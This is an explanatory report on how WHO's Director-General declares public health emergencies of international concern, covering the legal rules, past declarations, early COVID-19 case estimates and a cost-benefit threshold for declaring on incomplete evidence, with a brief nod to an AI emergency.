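# WHO Emergency Declarations Made on Incomplete Evidence, and Their Lessons for an AI Emergency

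## What is a public health emergency of international concern, and who declares it?

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal alert issued by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one. This power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that WHO's member states adopted in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed that the older rules were poorly suited to a new disease. Directors-General have since declared nine such emergencies, from swine flu in 2009 to the Ebola epidemic in May 2026, and they usually had to decide before anyone knew how large the outbreak was. An authority deciding whether to declare an emergency over a fast-spreading harm from AI systems would face the same difficulty.

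Unlike most treaties, the IHR bind every WHO member that does not object before a fixed deadline. By the end of 2025, they had 197 States Parties. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, amended them in 2024, and the amended text took effect for most States Parties on 19 September 2025.

### The definition

Article 1 defines a PHEIC as "an extraordinary event" that must both constitute "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease" and "potentially require a coordinated international response".

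The Regulations do not define "extraordinary". The word seems to exclude harm that is large but expected, such as that from malaria, which kills several hundred thousand people every year, mostly in the same places. An event can pose a risk to other states before any infected traveller has crossed a border, because Article 1 defines a public health risk as a likelihood that something may harm people's health. The test of a coordinated response is looser still. Because it includes the word "potentially", the Director-General has to show only that countries might need to act together.

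The IHR define disease without regard to origin or source, so a chemical leak or a release of radioactive material could also qualify. They define an event as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so WHO could in principle declare a PHEIC before anyone falls ill. Nobody has tried this, and all nine declarations so far have concerned viral diseases.

### From a hospital ward to Geneva

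Suppose a district hospital admits a dozen patients with fever and bleeding, and no laboratory has yet identified the cause. Local health workers must report what they know to the next level up. Once the report reaches the national authorities, they have 48 hours to assess it using Annex 2 of the IHR, a flow chart that sorts events into three groups.

Countries report even a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza straight to WHO. They use four questions to assess every event involving cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola or several other diseases, and any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause is unknown. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the 2024 amendments added to this last category an explicit mention of clusters of severe acute respiratory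 disease with an unknown or novel cause. That description fits the first reports from Wuhan in December 2019.

The four questions are whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are "yes", the state must notify WHO. In the hospital example, officials can easily answer the first two without a laboratory result or a reliable count of cases. Under the chart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, a state with fewer than two "yes" answers does not notify at this stage and reassesses when more information arrives.

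Annex 2 governs only what states must report. It makes smallpox and SARS automatically notifiable, but the Director-General still has to decide whether an emergency exists. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly describe these diseases as automatic PHEICs. The thresholds for notification and for a PHEIC also differ, since a likely trade ban counts towards notification but the Article 1 definition of a PHEIC does not mention trade.

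Under Article 6, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment, through its National IHR Focal Point, which must be reachable at all times. *International Health Regulations*, a guide from the US disease-control agency, CDC, describes the same timetable for the United States, with 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it. WHO may therefore hear of an urgent event as late as three days after the national government does, even when everyone follows the rules. The state must then keep sending WHO the information it has, including case definitions, laboratory results, and numbers of cases and deaths.

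Article 8 covers events for which a state lacks the information to answer the flow chart's questions. The state should still keep WHO advised and consult it on what to do. Until 2024, the wording was "may" rather than "should".

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from any other source without waiting for the government. In practice, that source can be the press, doctors, aid organisations or other governments. States must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours of finding evidence of a risk outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad. But before WHO acts on an unofficial report, it must put the report to the state concerned and try to verify it. That state then has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever public health information is available.

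WHO must also offer to help assess the event. If the state declines, WHO should share what it knows with other States Parties, provided the size of the risk justifies it (here too the 2024 amendments replaced "may" with "should"). The Regulations give WHO no right to send investigators without the state's consent, so WHO's assessment depends heavily on the government with the most to lose from that assessment.

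Confidentiality adds to that dependence. Under Article 11, WHO generally may not release a government's notification to other states until certain conditions are met, such as a PHEIC declaration by the Director-General, confirmed international spread, or evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed.

### What the Director-General must weigh

Article 12 places the decision with the Director-General, who must consider five matters:

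- information from the affected state or states
- the Annex 2 decision instrument
- the advice of the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts convened for the event
- scientific principles, the available scientific evidence and other relevant information
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic

The article does not rank these matters or set a standard of proof like those courts use, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt or the balance of probabilities. No number of cases, deaths or countries triggers a declaration. Article 1 comes closest to a standard when it defines scientific evidence as information that provides "a level of proof" by accepted scientific methods, but it does not specify what level is enough. Two Directors-General could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same information and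 both stay within the law.

Because the text sets no minimum, a Director-General may act on a few suspected cases, meaning patients with matching symptoms or exposure but no positive laboratory test. The lack of a minimum also makes it hard to prove afterwards that a Director-General who waited broke any rule.

States have 48 hours to assess an event, 24 hours to notify WHO and 24 hours to answer a WHO query. But neither Article 12 nor Article 49, which sets out the procedure, gives the Director-General a deadline to convene the committee or to decide.

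### Two routes to a declaration

A Director-General who thinks that a PHEIC is under way must first consult the states where the event is occurring, and their response determines the next step.

If they agree, paragraph 2 of Article 12 requires the Director-General to seek the committee's views on "appropriate temporary recommendations", the advice to states that accompanies a declaration. It does not require the Director-General to ask the committee whether the event is a PHEIC.

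If the Director-General and the affected state do not agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, paragraph 3 requires the full Article 49 procedure. The Director-General convenes the committee and gives it the relevant information, and the affected state may present its case. The committee then advises on whether the event meets the definition, and the Director-General makes the final determination. An objecting government can therefore force a committee hearing but cannot veto the Director-General's decision.

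For seventeen years the distinction had little practical effect, because Directors-General always convened a committee first. On 17 May 2026 the current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the Ebola emergency under paragraph 2 without a prior meeting, the first such case according to his remarks published by WHO (2026). He did not need the 2024 amendments to do this. The European Commission's marked-up text shows that they changed only a verb in paragraphs 2 and 3, so that the Director-General now consults the state where the event "is occurring" rather than where it "arises", which suits an outbreak that has already reached a second country.

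Paragraph 4 of the article lists the committee's advice among the matters that the Director-General "shall consider" in determining whether a PHEIC exists, but under the paragraph 2 procedure the committee may not have met by then. Paragraph 4 could mean whatever advice exists at the time, or it could require a committee opinion in every case. The first reading fits better with paragraph 2, which refers only the recommendations to the committee, but the text does not settle the question.

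### The Emergency Committee

The Director-General forms a new Emergency Committee for each event, selecting members from a roster of experts, and may also draw on WHO's other advisory panels. The Director-General also appoints the experts on the roster, although each State Party can have one expert of its choice included. Article 48 requires the Director-General to select members for the expertise the event calls for, with due regard to geographical balance. At least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state.

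The committee can meet by telephone or video. The Director-General sets the agenda, supplies the information and proposes any draft recommendations. The committee elects its own chair and writes a brief summary report of each meeting. The affected state has a right to present its views, but it may not ask for a postponement to do so.

Article 49 of the IHR has no voting rule for the Emergency Committee. It also doesn't provide for signed dissents, which members of a different body, the Review Committee, may attach to its report. The 2024 amendments place the Emergency Committee under WHO's general rules for expert panels, which may fill part of that gap. The committee only advises, and Article 49 leaves the final determination to the Director-General, although news reports often describe the committee as declaring an emergency. The Director-General can declare an emergency against the committee's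 advice or decline to declare one when the committee advises it.

### What a declaration changes

Once there is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. Article 18 lists many options, which range from advising that no specific measures are needed, through medical examinations, contact tracing and quarantine, to refusing entry to travellers from affected areas. Article 17 requires the Director-General to consider whether a measure restricts traffic or intrudes on people more than reasonably available alternatives would.

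Temporary recommendations expire three months after they are issued unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. The first set for the current Ebola epidemic appears in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), dated 22 May, so without an extension they would have expired in late August. The declaration itself has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, finds that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected state may propose ending it.

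Article 15 also says that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the determination to which they relate. The Director-General declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014, so on a plain reading its recommendations could not continue beyond the Assembly of May 2015. But according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, the committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026 and the Director-General extended the recommendations again. The extensions are consistent with Article 15 only if each renewed finding counts as a new determination.

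A PHEIC declaration adds little to what states are legally required to do. Article 1 of the IHR defines temporary recommendations as non-binding advice, so a government does not break the rules merely by ignoring them. WHO cannot close a border or order a state to open one. Most of the binding duties in the IHR, such as disease surveillance, notification and the capacity to respond promptly, apply whether or not there is a PHEIC.

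States may also go further than WHO recommends. Article 43 allows stricter measures if they rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and if no less restrictive measure would give the same protection. A state that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its public health reasons, unless WHO has recommended the measure. It must then review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but the IHR provide no penalty if it refuses. The 2024 amendments created an implementation committee, but they describe its work as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive".

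A declaration has some legal effects. It lifts the confidentiality of information that states have notified to WHO. Since the amendments, it also requires WHO to work for fair access to vaccines, medicines, tests and protective equipment, and to publish assessments of what countries need and what is available. States must collaborate and assist one another on request, subject to their own laws and available resources. A declaration releases no money by itself. In the 2024 negotiations, developing countries wanted a new fund but obtained a "coordinating financial mechanism" to help states find and use financing from other sources.

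A PHEIC therefore works mostly by drawing the attention of governments and donors to an official finding of international danger. They then decide what to do about it.

### The pandemic emergency

The 2024 amendments added a higher category, the pandemic emergency. This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease, which rules out chemical and radiological events, and it must meet four more conditions. The disease must have spread widely to and within several states, be exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk is enough to meet any of these three conditions. The disease must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

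The words "at high risk" matter most for a decision on incomplete evidence. They allow the Director-General to use the top category before hospitals are overwhelmed, although "high" again has no numerical threshold. The procedure is the same as for an ordinary PHEIC. After finding that a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency, and no Director-General has yet declared one. The May 2026 determination in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) states that the epidemic did not meet the criteria.

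The higher label has little additional legal effect under the IHR. For example, the duties on access to health products apply to any PHEIC. The label mainly serves as a signal. It is the only level besides the basic PHEIC, because member states rejected a proposal for an earlier, lower alert.

The new category does not apply in every country. By the end of 2025, eleven States Parties had rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. These seven states expected to withdraw their rejections later, so the list may now be shorter. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons, mainly concern about national sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an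 earlier amendment that shortened the timetable for future changes, so the 2024 amendments had a later starting date for them, 19 September 2026.

A state that has rejected the amendments stays under the older text. If a Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, that state would still face a PHEIC under rules it accepts, but it could reasonably argue that the higher category had no legal meaning for it. The question did not arise over Ebola in 2026 because neither the Democratic Republic of the Congo nor Uganda had rejected the amendments.

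### The declarations so far

Two of the nine emergencies, polio and the 2026 Ebola epidemic, remain in force. On 18 November 2026 Tedros kept the Ebola declaration in place on the committee's advice, according to Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026).

| Event | Declared | Ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
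| International spread of poliovirus | 5 May 2014 | In force |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika virus and associated birth defects and neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, first declaration | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
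| Mpox, second declaration | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force |

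## How can one judge an outbreak, and decide, before the cases are counted?

The IHR set no number of cases for declaring an emergency, and such a number would help little in the first weeks of a new disease, because confirmed cases mostly reflect infections from two weeks or more earlier. The Director-General has to estimate the size of the outbreak from indirect evidence, then decide how likely a serious event must be to justify the harm a declaration can do. Wuhan in January 2020 is the best-documented example, because several research groups published estimates while WHO was still deciding.

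### Why confirmed cases lag behind infections

A person who catches a new virus is counted only after several delays. Li, Guan and colleagues (2020) studied the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan and estimated that symptoms appeared an average of 5.2 days after infection. Patients who fell ill between 1 and 11 January saw a doctor an average of 4.6 days after their symptoms began and entered hospital after an average of 9.1 days, so admission came about two weeks after infection.

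If infections double every seven days and each takes 14 days to appear in the count, the count would include only a quarter of the people infected so far, even if every one of them eventually tested positive.

Many infected people were never tested. Wuhan received reagents for the standard laboratory test only on 11 January, and under the protocol of 3 January investigators sent samples to a national laboratory in Beijing. Outside Wuhan, confirming the first case in each province required positive results from both the city and the provincial laboratory (Wu, Leung and Leung, 2020, *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread*).

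Case definitions narrowed the count further. At first, patients counted as suspected cases only if they had a fever, pneumonia visible on an X-ray and a typical blood count. They also had to have a link to the Huanan seafood market or to someone with similar symptoms, or to have shown no improvement after three days of antimicrobial drugs. This definition excluded people with mild illness. It also made market customers easier to count than other patients, which could make the market look more important than it was. On 18 January the authorities replaced the market link with travel to Wuhan or contact with sick people from there.

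These delays could make a growing outbreak look finished. On 12 January WHO (2020) relayed China's report of 41 patients, none of whom had fallen ill after 2 January, and said that nobody had detected another case since 3 January. But when Li and colleagues later dated the symptoms of their 425 patients, they found that 248 had fallen ill between 1 and 11 January.

### Estimating Wuhan's cases from travellers

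Thailand and Japan were checking arrivals from Wuhan, and by 16 January 2020 they had found three infected travellers between them. A team at Imperial College London used those three cases to estimate the total number of cases in Wuhan without relying on the city's laboratories (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*).

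If each infected resident has a one in a hundred chance of flying abroad before anyone detects the illness, then three exported cases suggest about 300 cases at home. The team needed to know the real chance, and estimated it from three numbers:

- 3,301 international passengers left Wuhan's airport on an average day
- the airport served 19 million people
- an infected person could travel for about 10 days, made up of 5 to 6 days of incubation and 4 to 5 days between first symptoms and detection

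Dividing 3,301 by 19 million gives a daily chance of travel of about 0.0174%, or 0.174% over ten days. That is about 1 in 576, so each exported case represented roughly 576 cases in Wuhan, and three represented about 1,727.

The published figure is 1,723. The small difference probably arises because the statistical formula appears to leave out the cases found abroad. Subtracting those cases from the simple quotient and dropping the decimals reproduces all five estimates in the report.

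The inputs also agree reasonably well with other data. The passenger number came from 2018 airline figures, which the team corrected for the holiday surge and for less popular destinations. Wu and colleagues calculated 3,633 passengers a day from flight bookings for January and February 2019, and also assumed 19 million residents. Their passenger number would lower the estimate to about 1,570.

An estimate based on three people is bound to be rough, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 427 to 4,471 cases. An outbreak of 427 cases in Wuhan would produce 0.7 exported cases on average, and one of 4,471 would produce nearly eight, so three exported cases could plausibly occur by chance at either size.

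The estimate also depended on its assumptions. If the airport served only the 11 million people of the city proper, each of them was more likely to fly, and the estimate fell to 996. A detection window of eight days raised it to 2,155. One fewer exported case lowered it to 1,149, and one more raised it to 2,298. Nobody could tell from these figures whether Wuhan had 500 cases or 4,000, but the lowest bound in any of these scenarios, 190, was more than four times the official total of 44, which included the travellers.

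Most of the known biases probably made the estimate too low. The calculation covered only people ill enough to need hospital care, assumed that other countries would find every infected traveller, and ignored residents who flew home before they fell ill. The estimate could be too high if infection was more common among wealthier people, who fly more, or if some patients went abroad for treatment, because each exported case would then represent fewer cases at home.

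On 22 January the team published an update, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) cases in Wuhan* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020). By then there were seven exported cases among people who had fallen ill by 18 January. Seven times 576 is about 4,000 cases, and the team gave a range of 1,000 to 9,700. This range is wider than the one in the first estimate partly because it combines the intervals from three scenarios; the comparable interval for the main scenario alone was 1,700 to 7,800.

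The team warned against concluding from the two reports that the outbreak had more than doubled in six days. The number of exported cases was still very small, and some travellers from the earlier period had been added to the data late, so the two estimates could not show how fast the outbreak was growing.

WHO knew of the new estimate and printed it in its *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for 23 January, alongside another group's estimate of 4,050 infections and the official total of 581 confirmed cases. The close agreement between the two estimates was weaker support than it looked, because both groups assumed a ten-day window and a similar population around the airport.

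Later estimates were much higher. *Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak* (Leung and Wu, 2020), presented at a press conference on 27 January, estimated that 43,590 people in Wuhan had been infected by 25 January, with a range of 19,522 to 78,087. Four days later, Wu and colleagues published an estimate of 75,815 for the same date, with a range of 37,304 to 130,330. Both figures include people still incubating the virus, whom the Imperial reports left out, so one cannot read the increase from 4,000 as growth in the outbreak.

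Wu and colleagues had replaced the fixed ten-day window with a simulation of the epidemic. For each day, they multiplied the simulated number of people incubating the virus or infectious by the daily chance of flying abroad. They then looked for the transmission rate that best matched the dates when exported cases fell ill. This makes better use of the data, but it still depends on travellers being as likely to carry the virus as everyone else. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* found published estimates for late January ranging from 12,400 infections to Wu and colleagues' 75,815.

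### How much of the rise was testing catching up?

Confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 on 23 January to 7,818 on 30 January, the day of the declaration. This 13-fold rise in a week is equivalent to doubling every 1.9 days. Most estimates of the doubling time of the epidemic itself were longer.

Li and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 7.4 days, and Wu and colleagues 6.4. *Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID‐19) in China*, which used cases found outside Hubei province and corrected for reporting delays, gave 5.3 days. The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found eleven studies with average doubling times between 2.3 and 7.4 days. The table applies each of these to the 581 cases of 23 January, assuming that laboratories kept finding the same share of infections all week.

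| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Expected count on 30 January | Actual count, as a multiple of the expected one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.4 days | 1.9-fold | 1,120 | 7.0 |
| 6.4 days | 2.1-fold | 1,240 | 6.3 |
| 5.3 days | 2.5-fold | 1,450 | 5.4 |
| 2.3 days | 8.2-fold | 4,790 | 1.6 |

If the doubling time was 6.4 days, the spread of the virus would have roughly doubled the count. The remaining sixfold rise must have come mainly from more tests, broader case definitions and a shrinking backlog. If the doubling time was instead the shortest in the table, the spread of the virus would account for most, but not all, of the rise.

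The longer estimates seem safer for early January. Li and colleagues used only patients who had fallen ill by 4 January, because they expected doctors to find a growing share of cases once the outbreak was public. Some of the short estimates rest on official counts and may partly reflect increased testing. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*, for example, found that confirmed cases doubled every 2.5 days in Hubei and every 1.4 days in Hunan between 20 January and 9 February, but changes in such figures reflect changes in transmission only if the share of infections reported stays the same. This weakness is smaller in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, which used data on travel within China and still estimated a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days, so one cannot rule out fast growth.

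The daily figures are stronger evidence of a backlog. In WHO's *Novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), a set of slides from 30 January, the total rises 64% between one report and the next, from 2,798 to 4,598. An epidemic that doubles every 2.3 days grows by about 35% a day, and the official count grew faster than that on five of the seven days after 23 January. Many people were also still waiting for a result. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for 30 January listed 12,167 suspected cases in China and 7,736 confirmed.

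So the official curve made the outbreak look faster and much smaller than it was. According to *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, an early modelling study, the authorities detected only about 5% of Wuhan's infections between 1 and 22 January. Two other studies in the systematic review put the share at about 9%. At those rates, by the time an official who waits for 500 confirmed cases has them, roughly 5,500 to 10,000 people have been infected.

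### When is a declaration worth its cost?

Even with better estimates, the Director-General might declare an emergency that proves to be a false alarm, or wait while a serious outbreak spreads. A false alarm can reduce the affected country's trade and travel and divert money and attention from other diseases. Waiting can allow harm that a timely declaration would have prevented.

Call the cost of a false alarm C and the averted harm B, and let p be the probability that the event is serious. If the Director-General declares, there is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If the Director-General does not declare, the expected loss is p × B. Declaring is better when

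p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the same rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

If missing a serious event is as bad as raising a false alarm, the Director-General should declare an emergency when the probability that the event is serious is above 50%. If missing one is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. For a virus that could kill millions, a threshold near 50% is hard to defend unless one believes that declarations achieve very little.

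Here B is the benefit of a declaration minus the disruption it causes even when the danger is real. If one instead counts that disruption separately, as a loss C that occurs whether or not the danger is real, the threshold becomes C / B. The difference is small when B is much larger than C. If B is 20 times C, the thresholds are 4.8% and 5%.

The rule can guide the Director-General in the many cases where the legal definition of a PHEIC permits either answer, but it does not replace that definition.

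### The price of waiting a week

In practice the Director-General can also postpone the decision until better evidence arrives. On 23 January 2020 the Emergency Committee offered to meet again in about ten days, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). In ten days an outbreak grows 2.6-fold if it doubles every 7.4 days, and about 20-fold if it doubles every 2.3 days.

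Suppose that a study will show for certain, in one week, whether the event is serious. By waiting, the Director-General avoids any false alarm, which saves (1 − p) × C on average. But if the event is serious, a share of the benefit has gone by then. Call that share d. The expected loss from waiting is p × d × B, so it is better to declare at once when

p > C / (C + d × B)

In the next table, a missed serious event counts as four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20% when there is nothing to wait for. The benefit of a declaration is assumed to halve each time the outbreak doubles. This is only a rough guess, since contact tracing, for instance, may work well up to a certain number of cases and then fail suddenly.

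| Doubling time | 1,000 infections become, in a week | Benefit lost by waiting | Declare at once if the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 days | 8,250 | 88% | 22% |
| 3.5 days | 4,000 | 75% | 25% |
| 7 days | 2,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 14 days | 1,410 | 29% | 46% |
| 28 days | 1,190 | 16% | 61% |

An official who thinks a serious event slightly more likely than not can reasonably wait for the study if the outbreak doubles every month, but if it doubles every two or three days, waiting is almost as bad as not declaring at all. In January 2020, the doubling time was uncertain. Li and colleagues gave an interval of 4.2 to 14 days, which in this example puts the threshold for declaring anywhere between 27% and 46%.

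Real evidence is rarely conclusive, and that weakens the case for waiting. For an outbreak that doubles every seven days and has a 30% chance of being serious, declaring at once has an expected loss of 0.70C, and waiting for a perfect study has a slightly lower one of 0.60C. But if the study is right only 80% of the time, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.86C, because the Director-General may still miss a serious event or raise a false alarm after the delay.

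Sometimes the evidence could not change the decision. If the probability is already 80%, a reassuring result from the same study lowers it only to 50%, which is still above the threshold. The Director-General would declare an emergency whatever the study found, so waiting a week for it would achieve nothing.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if some plausible result would change the decision and would arrive before the outbreak has grown much. Confirmed case counts often fail on both points, since they arrive late and reflect changes in testing as well as the spread of the virus. Studies of who infected whom are more informative, but they can't produce evidence much faster than the virus spreads. Li and colleagues found that a patient's symptoms began an average of 7.5 days before those of the person they infected. Investigators would therefore need about 15 days to observe two more generations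 of infection, and the outbreak would double twice in that time.

### Objections to the rule

Nobody knows p, because the record of past coronaviruses was too short to give a reliable frequency and "serious" covers everything from a bad regional outbreak to a pandemic. But the Director-General only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 10% and informed people disagree over whether the probability is 20% or 70%, they should still agree on what to do. The Imperial estimates were useful in much the same way, since their wide range lay entirely above the official count. When the plausible range includes values on both sides of the threshold, the formula can't determine the decision.

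Numbers for B and C are harder to defend. Comparing the two means weighing deaths against lost trade and travel, and these may affect different people. The affected country suffers most of the harm from a false alarm, while much of the benefit of a declaration goes to countries the disease has not yet reached. A threshold that seems sensible to WHO can therefore seem reckless to the affected country's government.

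A second objection is that people who have lived through several false alarms may ignore the next declaration. C should include that loss of credibility. Suppose that B is 9 and C is 1, so that the threshold is 10%. If each false alarm reduces the benefit of the next declaration of a real emergency by a tenth, C rises to 1.9 and the threshold to about 17%, which is still far below 50%. WHO can also lose credibility by missing an emergency, and that loss belongs in B.

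A low threshold makes false alarms common even when every decision is correct. If a Director-General always declared at a probability of exactly 10%, nine out of ten declarations would be false alarms. Governments are unlikely to accept this unless WHO explains it to them in advance.

B may also be tiny, because a declaration averts harm only if governments respond to it. Suppose that joint action would avert harm worth 100 times C. If a declaration makes that action 10 percentage points more likely, B is 10 times C and the threshold is about 9%. If it adds only one point, B equals C and the threshold is 50%. C may also shrink when nobody reacts, but not necessarily in proportion, because governments can close their borders without funding any disease control. How states responded in 2020 is therefore central to the value of declaring early.

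Hindsight makes these decisions difficult to judge. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned how a historical conflict ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. The same can happen with outbreaks. The 248 patients who fell ill in Wuhan between 1 and 11 January are known now because laboratories tested them later, and WHO could not have counted them on 12 January. It is fairer to ask what a careful person could have worked out from the evidence available at the time, as the Imperial team did five days later. That would be easier if Directors-General recorded their probability estimates and their reasons before the outcome was known.

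### The precautionary principle and its critics

The threshold rule is compatible with the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, although some people would use the principle to reject the calculation. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The threshold rule never requires certainty, and it also takes costs into account.

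Stronger versions of the precautionary principle call for action against any grave threat until somebody proves it harmless, which in effect sets the threshold at zero. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that such a principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks that it would also forbid. Border closures during an epidemic, for example, can keep out medical staff and supplies, and fear of them can discourage a government from reporting its next outbreak.

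Defenders of precaution have a good reply when harm multiplies and the worst outcomes are extreme. In a short note on the new coronavirus on 26 January 2020, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb argued that averages are a poor guide to such threats. An official who underestimates a small probability of ruin cannot make up for it by being right on other occasions. They favoured restricting travel early, accepting limited losses to avoid unlimited ones.

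Their argument is stronger for the declaration than for the travel restrictions. A declaration is less disruptive than a closed border, and the Director-General can end it if the danger fades. It can also include advice against restricting travel. The critics' concern about harmful precautions applies mainly to what governments do after a declaration, so one can set a low threshold for declaring an emergency and a higher one for each disruptive measure.

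## What did the committee know in January 2020, and why did it wait?

When the Emergency Committee first met about the new coronavirus, on 22 January 2020, WHO's latest report listed 309 confirmed cases in China, six deaths, and four cases in other countries. The members split evenly over whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. They split again when they met the next day, and Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January. Critics have argued that the outbreak already met the legal definition at the first meeting. Judging that criticism requires distinguishing between the true state of the outbreak, what China had told WHO, and what the members heard.

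### From the first reports to the first meeting

WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, though not from a formal Chinese notification. *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, describes three routes. Taiwan's disease-control agency wrote to WHO after seeing press reports. WHO's monitoring system picked up a post on ProMED, a website for outbreak news. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission describing 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause.

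WHO (2020) nevertheless wrote in its mid-January outbreak notice that its China office "was informed" of the cluster. According to a report from the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), WHO later updated its timeline, and the Chinese Communist Party temporarily withdrew its claim to have notified WHO that day.

WHO asked for more information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. China replied that day with initial details of 44 cases, and on 5 January WHO alerted all governments.

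Scientists in China already knew much more. Three government laboratories had decoded the virus's full genome by 5 January, according to the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), which drew on interviews, internal documents and recordings of WHO's internal meetings. On 3 January the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, had forbidden laboratories to publish about the virus without permission. On 5 January a Shanghai laboratory under the virologist Zhang Yongzhen warned the commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the airways. The next day China's disease-control agency moved to its second-highest level of emergency response without announcing it, as a chronology from Oxford University Press (2024) also records.

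Other countries did not have the virus's genome until 11 January, when Zhang's team published it before the authorities did. Until then, a Thai laboratory that had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan could not show that it was the virus causing the outbreak there.

Even the death count depended on what doctors could test for. A 67-year-old man with a suspected infection died in Wuhan on 7 January, but the expert panel that reviewed his case had no diagnostic test and could agree only that he had pneumonia, according to Oxford University Press. The first death China acknowledged was that of a 61-year-old man on 9 January.

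WHO's mid-January notice relayed China's position that there were 41 confirmed cases, one death, no infected health workers and "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. There was already reason to doubt the last point. Thailand's patient, confirmed on 13 January, had no link to the Wuhan market, and outlets including Health Policy Watch reported this as a sign of person-to-person spread. At a press briefing, WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove said that limited spread between people was certainly possible. Hours later, WHO repeated on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. Meanwhile, on 14 January, China's top health official told the country's health authorities in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic.

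The public position changed on 20 January, when Zhong Nanshan, who had led a Chinese expert team to Wuhan, announced that people were infecting one another. A small WHO team visited the city on 20 and 21 January. WHO's regional office then wrote that there was "at least some human-to-human transmission" (Medical Xpress, 2021).

### What WHO staff said in private

In public, WHO's leaders praised China's openness throughout January, but the recordings obtained by the Associated Press show that their staff were frustrated. "We're going on very minimal information," Van Kerkhove told colleagues in one meeting. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained that the authorities were giving WHO information 15 minutes before state television broadcast it.

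Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, said that two to three weeks into the event WHO still had no laboratory diagnosis, no breakdown of patients by age, sex and location, and no curve of cases over time. He feared a repeat of SARS, when WHO had to keep asking China for updates, and in the second week of January he told colleagues to apply more pressure. He said WHO had to be consistent, since it had publicly rebuked Tanzania a few months earlier for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak.

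The problem persisted after Zhong's announcement. The WHO team in Wuhan heard about a cluster of infections among more than a dozen doctors and nurses, but did not obtain the "transmission trees" that show who infected whom. In its situation report of 22 January, WHO counted 16 infected health workers and acknowledged part of this gap, saying it had no detailed information about how they were exposed.

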